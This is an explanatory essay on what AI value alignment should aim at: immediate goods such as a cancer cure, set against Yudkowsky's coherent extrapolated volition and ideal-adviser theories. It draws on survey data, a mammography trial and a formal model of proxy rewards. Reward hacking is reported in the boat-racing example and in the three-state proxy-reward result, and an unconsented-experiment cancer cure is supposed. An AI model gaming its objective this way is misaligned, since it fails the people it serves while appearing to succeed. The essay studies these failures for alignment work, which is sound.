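# Immediate Goods in AI Value Alignment: What an AI Should Secure Before Longer-Run Aims

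## What an immediate good is

In AI alignment, the field that tries to get AI systems to do what people want, an immediate good is a concrete benefit that people already want from an AI and can name without first working out what it is ultimately for. A cure for cancer is the standard example. In the first wave of its Public Record survey, in late 2025, Anthropic (2026), the company behind the AI model Claude, asked nearly 52,000 Americans to choose three hopes for AI from a list of 17. Curing diseases like cancer or Alzheimer's came first, chosen by 48 percent, and helping people with disabilities came second, at 36 percent. Because respondents chose from a list, these figures are better evidence of which hopes appeal to people than of which ones they would have thought of themselves.

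Suppose someone outside the field asks a very powerful AI to cure cancer. The AI might clear every tumour with a treatment that leaves the patients no healthier, or it might find a real cure by experimenting on people who never agreed to it. Either result fits the request as worded, but the person would probably reject both, so the words "cure cancer" conveyed only part of the standard they had in mind. The dispute over immediate goods is about whether a list of such requests could be that standard, or whether the standard is something that underlies the list.

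### Value as a criterion

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the risks of advanced AI since the early 2000s, calls this standard "value". In reference articles from around 2015, he uses the word as a placeholder for whatever the speaker wants, or ought to want, in the final outcome for intelligent life that began on Earth. One speaker may mean human flourishing and another may mean fun. These views are still open to discussion, since people do argue one another out of positions. Yudkowsky uses a placeholder because the builders of an AI face much the same technical problems under most people's answers to what value is. They have to get the AI to identify what they care about, keep its preferences stable while it modifies itself, and leave themselves a way to recover if they described it wrongly. They can work on these problems while people continue to argue about ends.

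Much of the field has left that argument alone. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 papers on value alignment and found that 79 percent neither defined nor described what they meant by "values", while 82 percent used preferences as a stand-in for them. The high count for preferences is to be expected, because the sample was drawn from papers citing four well-known works on training AI with human feedback, which relies on preferences. The 79 percent is rough, because pairs of annotators agreed only about 75 percent of the time on whether a paper defined value at all (a kappa of 0.22, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), though it would have to be very wrong to change the picture. Smart and colleagues also quote a passage from a 2023 paper by Burns and colleagues that comes close to an immediate-goods attitude. Burns and colleagues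 assume that researchers need not settle the hard philosophical questions about human values before they can align a superhuman research model well enough to avoid an egregious catastrophe.

Yudkowsky uses "value" to mean the standard for judging an AI's results. This standard need not appear in the AI's own objective, which is the goal or reward its builders give it. He gives the example of an AI that works like a careful genie, whose only goal is to figure out what its users mean by an order, check with them, and carry it out. That goal doesn't mention health or flourishing. The builders have solved the alignment problem if running the genie leads to results that are good by the users' standard, but not if it follows every order faithfully and the results are terrible. So a person can believe an AI should be judged by whether cancer got cured and people kept their freedom, and also think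 it reckless to give any AI "cure cancer" as its objective.

*Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) distinguishes what a system's designers want (the ideal specification), the proxy they write down (the design specification), and what the system does (the revealed specification). In its example, a robot has to move a mug without breaking it or anything else. The designers cannot write down "do it sensibly", so they reward keeping some distance from other objects and penalise slowness. The objective is the design specification, and the criterion is the standard for judging the revealed specification. A system can meet its objective and still fail the criterion. In a boat-racing video game the paper describes, an AI learned that it could earn the most points by circling in a harbour and repeatedly setting itself on fire, without ever finishing the race.

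An objective that includes the user's own verdict can still go wrong, as a story in Yudkowsky's essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* illustrates. An imaginary device, the Outcome Pump, resets time until the future matches a description. It has a regret button, and any future in which the user presses it gets a huge negative score. A burning beam falls on the user before they can reach the button, so it stays unpressed and that future still scores well. In *If We Succeed*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2022) makes the general point that people have very little chance of specifying their objectives completely and correctly for a machine that acts in the real world. He would rather have machines that remain uncertain about what people want and learn it from their behaviour. The criterion then remains in people's own preferences, and nobody has to write it down.

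### The 2015 definition and its rivals

Immediate goods are one answer to the question of what people should want from an AI. On this view, as Yudkowsky defined it in 2015, people should want a list of goods or features of the outcome. His three examples were a cure for cancer, letting humans make their own decisions, and keeping the world from destruction by a "paperclip maximizer", the field's standard example of an AI that turns everything into paperclips because its objective is to have as many as possible. These examples differ in kind. A cure is something the AI could produce and hand over, letting people decide restricts how the AI does everything else, and avoiding destruction means that something never happens. But anyone can sincerely ask for any of them without holding a theory of the good life.

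Yudkowsky's placeholder stands for how things finally turn out, so a cancer cure, which is not a final outcome, does not fit it well. This mismatch is partly why he suspected that such lists were immature and would change as the speaker thought further.

The main rival is reflective equilibrium, which defines value as whatever people would want at the limit of knowing more, thinking longer, understanding themselves better and having more self-control. Yudkowsky's own proposal, coherent extrapolated volition, is a version of this view. A more down-to-earth view, standard desires, identifies value with the qualities people already find most desirable. Its proponents usually refer to a list by the philosopher William Frankena, which is reproduced in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value*. The list includes life, consciousness, health, knowledge, beauty, friendship,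 adventure, novelty and a good reputation. The simple purpose view holds that value is only one thing, and everything else is either a means to it or a distraction. Yudkowsky's example is the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, who, according to Yudkowsky, told a conference that the only proper goal of any agent is to compress its sensory information better.

Frankena listed what is good in itself, after some philosophical sorting, so his list includes health but not cancer treatment. Someone answering off the cuff doesn't sort goods this way and might name both. The two views are easy to confuse because Frankena's list looks much like a list of immediate goods.

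The remaining rival is moral error theory, the view that talk of what is really right or fair is a mistake and that there is only what particular people happen to want. An error theorist would still prefer that an AI not turn them into paperclips. Yudkowsky observes that in practice the view mostly ends up as an immediate-goods theory. If there are no true final ends to discover, only present wants are left to judge by. The best-known error theorist, J. L. Mackie, allowed for judgments of this kind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Theory* (2008), he thought the error lay only in claims that something is good without reference to anybody's ends, so "A cancer cure is good, given what I care about" can still be true.

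Yudkowsky also mentions people who think the question is misconceived, for instance because they expect any sufficiently intelligent mind to arrive at the right ends by itself. They see no need for a list or any other criterion for aligning an AI.

### Instrumental and terminal goods

People want some things because they lead to others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of money, which can buy a house in a good school district. The house may be good only because it leads to an adequate education, which may in turn be good only for what it leads to. The traditional argument is that this chain must eventually reach something that is good not just for what it leads to. Philosophers call such a thing intrinsically or finally good. Writers on AI usually call it "terminal" and call the earlier links in the chain "instrumental".

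In his essay *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, Yudkowsky separates the two formally, by describing an idealised decision-maker with four components: a list of possible outcomes, a list of available actions, a utility U for each outcome, and the probability P of each outcome given each action. The decision-maker picks the action with the highest expected utility:

EU(action) = the sum, over all outcomes, of P(outcome | action) × U(outcome)

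In Yudkowsky's example, the outcomes are that your sister lives or dies, and the actions are to give her penicillin or not. Suppose her living has utility 1 and her dying 0, and that penicillin raises her chance of living from 0.3 to 0.9. Giving it has an expected utility of 0.9, and withholding it 0.3. Penicillin isn't part of the utility function U, so its whole advantage comes from the probabilities. If she turns out to have an illness that penicillin can't treat, that advantage disappears, but her living still has utility 1. In the formalism, terminal values belong to outcomes and instrumental values to actions, and Yudkowsky compares them to two data types in a programming language that never convert into each other. You might not bother to save her if you knew that a black hole was about to swallow the Earth, but he cautions that this wouldn't mean you wanted her alive only as a means.

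Ordinary wishes are harder to sort into means and ends. For Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, a version of Claude interviewed 80,508 of the company's users and asked what AI would do for them if they could wave a magic wand. Many began with productivity. When the interviewer asked what getting their wish would make possible, they named further aims, such as automating e-mail to have more time with family. An office worker in Colombia was glad to have cooked with their mother one Tuesday instead of finishing tasks. These answers illustrate a chain from means to ends well, but they are weaker evidence that people had those ends all along, because people asked what a thing is for can usually find something to say. The interviewer may also have stopped asking before it reached the end of the chain.

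An immediate good can be instrumental, terminal or both. The cancer cure is a means to health. Deciding things for oneself is harder to classify, since some people value it for the choices it leads to and others would want it even if they chose badly. The person making the list does not have to know whether a good is instrumental or terminal. This makes the list easier to write, but critics regard it as a weakness.

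### Three senses of "immediate"

A good can be immediate in at least three senses. It can come soon. It can be specified directly, meaning that someone names the outcome itself instead of deriving it from a theory of final ends. Or it can be familiar, meaning close to what people now understand and would endorse. Yudkowsky's definition doesn't mention timing. It relies mainly on directness and partly on familiarity, since the items are things people already want.

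| Case | Soon in time? | Specified directly? | Close to what people now endorse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cancer cure that takes thirty years | No | Yes | Yes |
| Preventing human extinction | It starts now and never finishes | Yes | Yes |
| Letting people decide for themselves | It starts now and never finishes | Yes, though loosely | Yes |
| A pleasant distraction | Yes | Yes | Often not |

A cancer cure that takes thirty years is still an immediate good, because people who want one today know exactly what they are asking for, even though many of them will not live to see it. Delay may reduce a good's value, but it doesn't change what kind of good it is. Russell imagines general-purpose AI raising everyone on Earth to a living standard that would be respectable in a developed country, which he describes as a prosaic goal. He puts the net present value of the extra income at $13.5 quadrillion,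 with future income discounted at 5 percent. If the technology is phased in over twenty years, the figure drops to $6.8 quadrillion. The delay halves the value by this measure, but anyone who wanted the higher living standard immediately would recognise the later one as the same good.

Preventing extinction is the clearest example of an immediate good that isn't short-term. It is direct, familiar and easy to explain, but its consequences reach further than those of anything else on the list, because everyone who might live later depends on it. Someone who cares only about people now alive and someone who cares mostly about the far future can both include it, for different reasons. Letting people decide for themselves is also open-ended, but it is vaguer. It can also conflict with other goods on the list, as when people who are free to refuse the cure do so.

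The pleasant distraction is the opposite case. It comes at once and people can ask for it by name, but many would not be grateful to an AI that gave them a lot of it. Askell and Carlsmith, in *Claude's Constitution*, the document Anthropic uses to shape its model's character, warn that it is easy to build a technology that serves people's short-term interest to their long-term detriment. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) uses "immediate" in this sense, for the momentary satisfaction that conversational ratings and pairwise comparisons pick up, and argues that training on such signals favours instant gratification over long-term welfare. That may well be right, but the criticism concerns momentary satisfaction and gives no reason to think less of a cure for cancer.

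Whether the distraction counts as an immediate good depends on what people say when they judge the results. Someone can want every minute of an evening's scrolling and still not count it, the next morning, as something the AI did well. In that case it fails as a criterion for that person, even though they really wanted it. This test allows a little reflection, but how much it should allow is an open question, because a person who looks back for long enough, with enough new information, is reporting an extrapolated want rather than a present one.

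A goal can also be direct without being familiar. Some who hold the standard-desires view expect the best outcome to be most of the reachable universe turned into superintelligent life enjoying itself. One can state that goal in a sentence, without appealing to what people would want on reflection, but few people who hope for a cancer cure would recognise it as what they had been asking for.

### Requests, needs and near-term harms

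A user's passing request is narrower than an immediate good. Askell and Carlsmith use the phrase "immediate desires" for the specific outcomes a person wants from one interaction, and distinguish these from the person's final goals, autonomy and wellbeing. If a programmer asks for code to be edited so that its tests stop failing, a model that special-cases the tests does what the request literally says but misses the final goal, which is working code. A request belongs to one person and ends with the task, whereas a list of immediate goods is a standard for everything the AI brings about. "Cure cancer" is a request when a user types it into a chat window, but an immediate good when it appears on such a list.

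*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues that alignment only means something relative to a specified target, and takes a list of candidates from the philosopher Iason Gabriel: instructions, intentions, preferences, interests and values. An immediate good is probably closest to a preference about results that many people happen to share, though it doesn't fit neatly into any of these categories.

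Basic needs and immediate goods overlap but are not the same. Food and medicine are needs because they are good for people, whether or not people ask for them, and a child needs a vaccination even if they would much rather avoid it. Something counts as an immediate good because people want it, and they may want things well beyond what they need. In Anthropic's interviews, 5.6 percent of people mainly wanted help with creative work, such as making games or films, and the 2015 definition does not exclude this.

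Finally, "near-term AI harms" is a phrase from policy debate that usually refers to damage from systems that exist already or soon will, as opposed to dangers from far more capable ones. Russell makes roughly this distinction, listing surveillance, disinformation, bias and autonomous weapons as worries about present AI and treating general-purpose AI separately. The public mostly fears near-term harms. Anthropic found that 64 percent of its American respondents worried about job loss, 56 percent about people losing the ability to think for themselves and 52 percent about misinformation, and that they cited criminal use more often than AI "going rogue". Some of these fears concern immediate goods, such as keeping one's job. But the policy distinction would split Yudkowsky's three examples of immediate goods, which include both curing cancer and preventing destruction by a paperclip maximizer,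 a danger that debate treats as far-off.

It is still an open question whether a list of immediate goods is a sound standard for judging what an AI has done, and whether an aligned AI should put these goods before longer-run aims, whatever the right standard is. The answers can differ. For example, someone who thinks that value lies in what people would want after long reflection may still want the AI to prevent extinction first, because people have to be alive to reflect.

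## Extrapolated values and how far they lie from present wishes

Anyone who thinks value lies in what people would want after reflection needs a way to work out what that is. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, begins with an example. There are two boxes, A and B, and exactly one contains a diamond. Fred wants the diamond, guesses that it is in box A, and asks you for box A. You know that it is in box B. If you do as he asks, he will open an empty box and wish he had asked for the other one. Yudkowsky says that Fred's decision was for box A but his volition was for box B.

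You could help Fred by telling him where the diamond is, opening both boxes and letting him look, handing him box B, or slipping the diamond into box A while he isn't watching. You could also let him get it wrong so that he chooses more carefully next time. But someone who hands him box A and sees no problem because he got what he chose hasn't helped him.

To get from the decision to the volition, a helper needs a model of how Fred chooses that separates what he wants (the diamond) from what he believes (that box A contains it). The helper then corrects the belief and runs the model again. Suppose Fred thinks there is a 70 percent chance that the diamond is in box A and a 30 percent chance that it is in box B, and he assigns utility 1 to the diamond and 0 to an empty box. By his estimate, box A has an expected utility of 0.7 and box B has 0.3. With the correct probabilities, box A has 0 and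 box B has 1. The correction changes his choice without changing his utilities, which is why it still makes sense to call the new choice his.

Yudkowsky applies the same method to a more dangerous case in a comment on Muehlhauser and Williamson's *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* (2013). A person is about to drink a glass of bleach, thinking it is water. An accurate model of the person will predict that they drink it, so an AI needs more than prediction to decide what to fetch them. He warns that wants and beliefs are much harder to separate in real people, and he expects the main practical difficulty to be extracting consistent wants from an accurate model of a human being.

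### Four conditions

Coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, extends this treatment from Fred to everyone alive. An AI would work out what people would wish for under four conditions and act where those wishes agree.

The diamond case illustrates *knew more*. *Thought faster* also covers thinking better. For example, someone might plan to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, then realize after another week's thought that three ropes and a teddy bear would be enough.

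The phrase *were more the people we wished we were* allows for larger changes. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred has decided to murder Steve and says that Steve hurts people and has to be stopped. An AI that could inspect Fred's mind would find that he made up this justification and wants to kill Steve because he hates him. It would also find that Fred believes hatred is never a good reason to kill, and that he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. A less hateful Fred, as the AI models him, would be horrified by the plan. Yudkowsky concludes that killing Steve is not part of Fred's volition, even though Fred has decided to do it.

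Because nobody forms their views alone, *had grown up farther together* requires the AI to model how people would influence one another as they learned.

Agreement depends on how strong and settled people's wishes are, as well as how many people share them, so a strong and settled wish of 10 percent of humanity might outweigh a weak and confused one of 60 percent. Yudkowsky offers CEV only as a starting point. It is meant to find out what people would want a powerful AI to do, and they might want to replace CEV with something else.

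### Spread, muddle and distance

Yudkowsky uses three measures, which he calls ad hoc, to describe how far one can rely on an extrapolation. Spread is unpredictability, as when there is a 30 percent chance that you will want a banana tomorrow, depending on things nobody can compute. Muddle is inconsistency, as when you would not want the banana if you got it but would complain if you didn't. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to your present self, and it also reflects how firm the steps towards that wish were.

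| Distance | How the present person would take it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | It is what they actually decided | Fred asks for box A |
| Short | They would readily agree once someone explained | Fred wants box B |
| Medium | They would need long education and argument, and then find it obvious | Fred does not want to kill Steve |
| Long | They would find it incomprehensible | Our remote future selves prize cheesecake for reasons we cannot follow |

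The distance between a person's present wishes and extrapolated values depends partly on what people are used to. Yudkowsky suspects that if people routinely edited their own minds, Fred's later horror at having wanted to kill Steve would seem no stranger than his disappointment at an empty box, and everyone would consider the distance short.

Immediate goods are at the near end of this scale. Someone who asks for a cancer cure would rule out experiments on unwilling patients as soon as someone mentioned them, much as Fred would switch to box B. So anyone who reads a list of immediate goods sensibly is already extrapolating a little, and the dispute with Yudkowsky is about how far to go.

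A question like what code a superintelligent AI should run lies at the other end. Yudkowsky makes Fred a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of artificial intelligence. He would need years of teaching to answer, and he would have to settle moral questions that he doesn't yet know how to ask. He might develop in different directions and write different programs, and today's Fred might not recognise any of the future Freds who wrote them. Yet even without that teaching, and even if he doesn't know what a paperclip or a solar system is, he would not want anyone to build a machine that turned the solar system into paperclips. Avoiding that outcome is one of the three immediate goods in the 2015 definition.

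A difference of degree doesn't settle who has the last word when a person has heard the explanation and still says no. Yudkowsky thinks that between friends the person does, because people are bad at extrapolating one another and too fond of interfering for someone else's own good. He takes a different view of very powerful machines. Suppose a genie warns Fred that his wish is dangerous, Fred tells it to stop answering back, and it grants the wish, which kills him. Yudkowsky sees little moral difference between this and shooting Fred. Someone who favours immediate goods could agree about the fatal wish, since staying alive is one of those goods, and still want the person to have the last word with an AI in most other cases.

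### Why CEV would probably start with near goods

Yudkowsky was willing to extrapolate a long way, but an AI built to his description would probably begin with goals close to people's present wishes. It would need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about, since it should be "conservative about saying 'yes,' and listen carefully for 'no.'" Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that our unimaginably distant extrapolated selves would attach a huge value to cheesecake. That may be a poor reason to fill everybody's life with cheesecake now, but it is probably a good reason to stop people destroying the cheesecakes that exist. By this rule, preventing extinction is easy to justify. Curing cancer needs more agreement, but people already want a cure, so the case for it depends little on extrapolation. A utopia that nobody can understand is harder to justify, because the AI would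 have to bring it about and it lies far from what people want now.

The AI is also supposed to leave options open by waiting where humanity's course depends on choices that people have not yet made. If the extrapolation becomes too chaotic, the young AI leaves the problem pending and calls a programmer, or shuts itself down, rather than guessing. Waiting would presumably delay distant aims more than near ones, because the choices still to be made affect the distant future more than they affect whether people want to survive the year.

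Yudkowsky guesses that people would want an AI to give what he calls "emergency first aid", getting civilisation out of danger while leaving humanity to do its own work and decide its own future. He also guesses that the more obvious a need is, the more likely people's medium-distance wishes are to agree on it. A short list of emergency measures would also require far less detail than a plan for the future. The AI might be 99 percent confident that between 78 and 82 percent of people would support a given step, even if it couldn't predict any one person's considered view. Yudkowsky doesn't say which measures he has in mind, though keeping people alive must be among them, and he has no data on how agreement varies with urgency.

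In this scheme, the AI puts immediate goods first because people's extrapolated wishes would agree on them. If those wishes turned out to favour something else, the AI would have no separate reason to put a cure or anyone's freedom first. Someone who judges an AI by whether it secures immediate goods would call that a failure.

When Yudkowsky published the essay, he marked parts of it as obsolete, mainly the rules about how much agreement the AI needs, including the one about "yes" and "no". He had come to think that such rules would make it too hard for people to replace the programmers' first design with a better one. He reclassified them as "auxiliary dynamics", features of a world that people might like to live in, and thought the AI's initial design should contain them only if they don't get in the way of improving that design. A later answer in the same essay still provides for "long-distance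 vetoes". He left the passages on open options and first aid unchanged.

### The 1800 test

The diamond example shows that people can be wrong about a simple fact. They can also be wrong in ways that no simple fact would correct, which is the argument for extrapolating further. Yudkowsky imagines Americans of 1800 looking at the America of 2000. Abolitionists might be glad that slavery was gone. Others would be appalled that federal law had forced every state to accept what they saw as a few white people's opinion that black people were people. He thinks even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage, and some might have wondered whether abolition was a good idea if it led to that.

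A powerful AI that took its standard from a list drawn up in 1800 could have held the country to those views indefinitely. Yudkowsky assumes that his own time has similar blind spots, and among the practices that later people might regard as crimes he mentions keeping chimpanzees in cages and sending children to school. If he wrote down ten inalienable rights for an AI to protect, he says, he would get at least three wrong. (He also worries about what such a list would leave out, which is a separate problem.)

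Some immediate goods pass this test more easily than others. People in 1800 wanted to be rid of smallpox, and hardly anyone now thinks they were mistaken. "Letting people make their own decisions" would have done much worse, because the men who wrote the list would have left out the people they enslaved. But enslaved people already wanted freedom in 1800, and nobody had to extrapolate their wishes to discover it. Part of the problem was therefore who got to write the list. Giving everyone a say would have improved it without any further reflection, although it would not have settled the conflict between what enslaved people wanted and what their owners wanted.

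The test also depends on the assumption that the changes since 1800 were improvements. That is easy to accept about slavery, but harder to know about changes still to come. Yudkowsky says that something in humanity's future is guaranteed to horrify people today, because things will get better. A future that had gone badly wrong would horrify them too, so they couldn't tell from their horror which kind of future they were seeing. He considers appointing a "Last Judge", a broad-minded person who would look at the predicted outcome and approve or veto it before the AI acted. A judge from 1800 might have vetoed a future without slavery, but without any judge, a badly mistaken extrapolation could go ahead unnoticed. Yudkowsky leaves the question open and says it deserves its own essay.

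### Too many ideal selves

Muehlhauser and Williamson trace philosophers' attempts to idealise people's preferences from Henry Sidgwick in 1874 through John Rawls, John Harsanyi and Peter Railton. According to ideal-adviser theories, something is good for a person if a fully informed and rational version of that person would advise them to pursue it. The theories refer to what this version would advise, rather than what it would want for itself, because the two versions have different needs. If you want to see a film, it is good for you to look up when it starts, but your fully informed self already knows and has no wish to look it up.

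Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argued that this approach is unworkable. An adviser who compares all the lives you might lead has to know what each is like from the inside, but some experiences prevent others. Someone who has kissed many times can't experience a first kiss as a person who had never kissed anyone would. The adviser might live each life in turn, forget it before starting the next, and recover all the memories at the end. Sobel replies that this process might drive the adviser mad, and that someone with so many memories may be unable to judge a life as it seemed to the person living it. He also objects that people change over time, so each person would have many ideal selves who give conflicting advice, and that an adviser used to perfection might decide that its original, limited self was better off dead.

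The philosopher Connie Rosati made a related argument in 1995, which Norlin (1995) set out in a review. An ordinary person can fully appreciate a life of sympathetic attention to others, or one of resolute obtuseness, only if they are already a certain sort of person. An adviser who could appreciate both lives would be so changeable that it would have no personality of its own from which to prefer one. Norlin concludes that Rosati shows such an adviser is hard to imagine, but doesn't show that it is impossible.

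Muehlhauser and Williamson suggest replacing the single adviser with a parliament, an idea they take from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. An AI would simulate versions of a person from different starting times and along different paths of development, and have them vote and trade with one another. These versions could then reach a decision together, and none would have to live through every possible life and forget each one. But the ideal selves may still feel contempt for the original person, and if most of a person's possible selves are mad, the parliament may make mad decisions. One reader asked why a parliament should settle conflicts within a person when it does not finally settle conflicts between people.

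In a further comment on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, Yudkowsky accepts the parliament as the best model so far, but he doubts that living a life always makes someone the best judge of it. If he became addicted to heroin, he would think heroin was a wonderful idea, but he doesn't want an AI to treat that as a reason to give him any. He would rather the AI use his current values to evaluate the lives he might lead. This seems a sensible answer to Sobel, and it ties extrapolation more closely to the present person than talk of ideal selves suggests.

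Even with unlimited computing power, someone would have to decide where to start, what to teach first and which changes count as growth. A man might become a monk if he read one set of books first and a banker if he read another first. Asking his ideal self which order was right would be circular, and a thoroughly brainwashed person also approves of the process that produced him. Yudkowsky concedes that different reasonable definitions of volition might lead to different endpoints, but says this is acceptable as long as people end up in a "Nice Place to Live". Judging what counts as nice requires a standard, which can't come from the extrapolations that disagree. The obvious source is what people already recognise as a good life.

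These objections are strongest against extrapolation as a definition of what is good for someone, because a definition has to be right every time. Muehlhauser and Williamson point out that CEV is meant to find out roughly what people value, so it can tolerate some mistakes. The blogger Gwern, in *Against utilitarianism*, reconstructs Sobel's argument and finds that it depends on the premise that the judging system must never err. He also quotes the philosopher Mark Murphy, who thinks that a theory that requires less information might escape both Sobel's and Rosati's criticisms. Fred needs to learn only one fact, and any possible version of him that an AI consults will say box B if he still wants the diamond.

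### Why the ideal self should count

Even if there were only one ideal self, it would be fair to ask why anyone should do what it says. Rosati argues that a person's good has to connect with what that person cares about, and the ideal self may care about other things. As Norlin puts it, a chocolate-hater need not order chocolate pie just because an imaginary chocolate-obsessed version of her wants her to. Rosati's example is a woman who freely tells her friends their faults. Her ideal self can understand how this makes them feel only by empathising with them. If the woman lacks empathy, she may not care what her ideal self wants.

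Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies that people's ideals about what sort of person to be are part of what motivates them. If the blunt woman wishes she were kinder, then advice from a kinder version of her connects with something she cares about. CEV's third condition expresses much the same idea. It is reasonable to discount Fred's plan to kill Steve because Fred hopes to become someone who hates nobody. A person with no such hope is a harder case, because none of their present motives supports the change.

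The philosopher David Enoch asks why anyone who thinks that desires make things good would want to correct desires. People replace the battery in a watch because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If the time were whatever the watch showed, a slow watch would be as accurate as any other. Likewise, if wanting something makes it good for you, there seems to be no independent truth that better-informed desires could match more closely.

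Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, answers this challenge, though he had attacked full-information theories himself. He compares idealisation to a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best. The testers vary the order of the flavours and have the person cleanse their palate between them, so that the person finds out what each flavour is really like. They have no view about which flavour ought to win. Similarly, a desire based on a false picture of something is in a sense not a desire for that thing as it is. Better-informed wants need not feel alien either, just as visitors who ask local people where to eat don't feel that the answer threatens their own tastes.

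Sobel's answer works well for Fred, who would say that he wanted the diamond all along. It justifies giving people information, but it doesn't obviously justify making them cleverer or kinder. Some slaveholders in 1800 must have known quite well what slavery was like for the people they enslaved, yet they carried on. Changing their minds would have taken long argument or a change of character, which Sobel's reasoning doesn't cover. If defenders of immediate goods accept only the corrections that people would agree to at once, their list may contain errors as bad as those of 1800. But if they accept more, they need to explain why the changed person's wishes should count.

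Yudkowsky says that a coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) has no moral authority, and that he would have no obligation to change his opinions if it disagreed with him. He could imagine turning the world over to a volition that nobody now understands, but only if there were a reason that people could understand.

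## Two faults in lists of goods: means taken for ends, and goods left out

Anyone can read a list of immediate goods and say whether they want them, which nobody can do with an extrapolated volition far from their present wishes. But Yudkowsky suspected that the people who wrote such a list would soon change their minds about it.

He argues that when people first consider the alignment problem, they look for valuable things an AI could do, and a list they make quickly will often include means as well as ends. They value a means for the end it serves. For example, someone who would reject a cancer cure that left patients no healthier is judging the cure by its effect on health. With more reflection, people will probably notice this and replace the means with ends. He concludes that the list is an immature version of some more final view of value.

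It is hard to dispute that quick lists of goods include means as if they were ends, since the best-known item on them, a cancer cure, is a means. People care about anything that is purely a means only because of its ends, but not everything on the list is purely a means. For someone who wants to make their own decisions for the sake of it, and not just for better results, making those decisions is already an end and doesn't need to be replaced on the list.

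The prediction about reflection is the weakest step. Yudkowsky had no evidence about how people revise such lists, and he offered the argument as grounds for suspicion, not as a proof. Someone who replaces "cure cancer" with "let fewer people die of cancer" has improved the list by moving closer to an end, but is still naming an immediate good. They would abandon the immediate-goods view only if they kept revising until they reached something as abstract as flourishing, and then judged an AI by nothing else.

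### Which result of a cancer trial is the good?

We can test the argument on a large medical trial. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report randomly assigning about 106,000 Swedish women to one of two kinds of breast screening. In the standard kind, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other, an AI system sorted the mammograms for reading by one radiologist or two, and helped the radiologists spot cancers.

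Screening with AI support found 80.5 percent of cancers, against 73.8 percent without it, and the rate of false alarms was the same. But the trial's main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years of the last one. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it. A difference this size, 12 percent, could easily arise by chance (p = 0.41), and the data are compatible with anything from 35 percent fewer interval cancers to 18 percent more. Gommers and colleagues had set out to show that AI support was no more than 20 percent worse on this measure, and they did.

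Detection is a means, because finding a cancer helps a woman only if earlier treatment makes her life longer or better. Screening also finds some cancers that would never have troubled her, and doctors call this overdiagnosis. The 80.5 percent figure is the share of all known cancers that screening found, so every extra cancer found raises it, harmless or not. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) gives detection rates of 6.4 per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 without. If all the extra 1.4 had been harmless and interval cancers had stayed at 1.76 per 1,000, the share would still have risen from about 74 percent to about 78 percent.

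Having fewer interval cancers is closer to what women care about, but it is also a means. Sánchez points out that the trial measured neither deaths from breast cancer nor overdiagnosis, so the effect of AI support on either is unknown. In *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel is more hopeful because most of the extra cancers were small, invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes, which it takes as a sign of real benefit. That is reasonable, although a small tumour might have grown too slowly to matter.

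So the immaturity argument is convincing here. A woman who said she wanted AI to find more cancers would probably change her mind if she learned that just as many women died and more had needless surgery. But the trial also shows why sensible people keep means on their lists. Counting deaths would probably take many more years, and health services have to decide before then whether to use the AI. Until they know how patients fared, they need the detection rate as evidence. Means can stay on a list for that reason, but counting them as goods in their own right is a mistake.

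### When a means earns its own reward

This mistake can be serious. If an AI gets some credit for a step that people value on the way to a goal, it may not head for the goal. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) prove this in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, using a world with only three states.

The reward is 0 in the common state, −1 in the instrumental state, which stands for a means, and a large number M in the terminal state, which stands for the end. At each step the agent chooses to move or to stay. Moving from the common state takes it to the instrumental state with a small probability ε and otherwise leaves it where it is. Moving from the instrumental state always takes it to the terminal state. The agent can stay in the common or the instrumental state indefinitely, but from the terminal state it always returns to the common state at the next step. People want the highest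 average reward per step over the long run.

Let M be 20 and ε be 0.01. An agent that always moves spends an average of 100 steps in the common state and then one step in each of the others. A round averages 102 steps and brings −1 + 20 = 19, or about 0.186 per step. An agent that goes to the instrumental state and stays there gets −1 per step, and no policy does worse than that.

Now suppose the designers write a proxy reward that is correct everywhere except in the instrumental state, where they put 1 instead of −1.

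| What the agent does | True reward per step | Proxy reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Always moves | 0.186 | 0.206 |
| Stays in the common state | 0 | 0 |
| Stays in the instrumental state | −1 | 1 |

An agent that maximises the proxy reward will choose the worst policy available, even though the proxy reward for the end is still twenty times that for the means. The agent can collect the large reward only once every 102 steps, but the small one at every step.

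To say how badly a proxy confuses means with ends, Marklund and colleagues compare the true reward r of each state with its value V*. The value of a state is the total reward, over and above the long-run average, that an agent can expect from that state onwards if it follows the best policy. If we set the value of the common state at 0, the instrumental state has a value of 18.6 and the terminal state 19.8. Being in the instrumental state costs 1, but it is worth nearly as much as the terminal state because it leads straight there. A proxy r̂ conflates reward and value if, for some positive number c and some number k,

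c r̂ + k = (1 − β) r + β V*, with β greater than 0 and at most 1.

The number β is the degree of conflation. At β = 1 the proxy is pure value, and near 0 it is almost entirely true reward. The numbers c and k only rescale and shift the proxy, so they don't change which policy scores best. The proxy in the table has a β of about 0.10.

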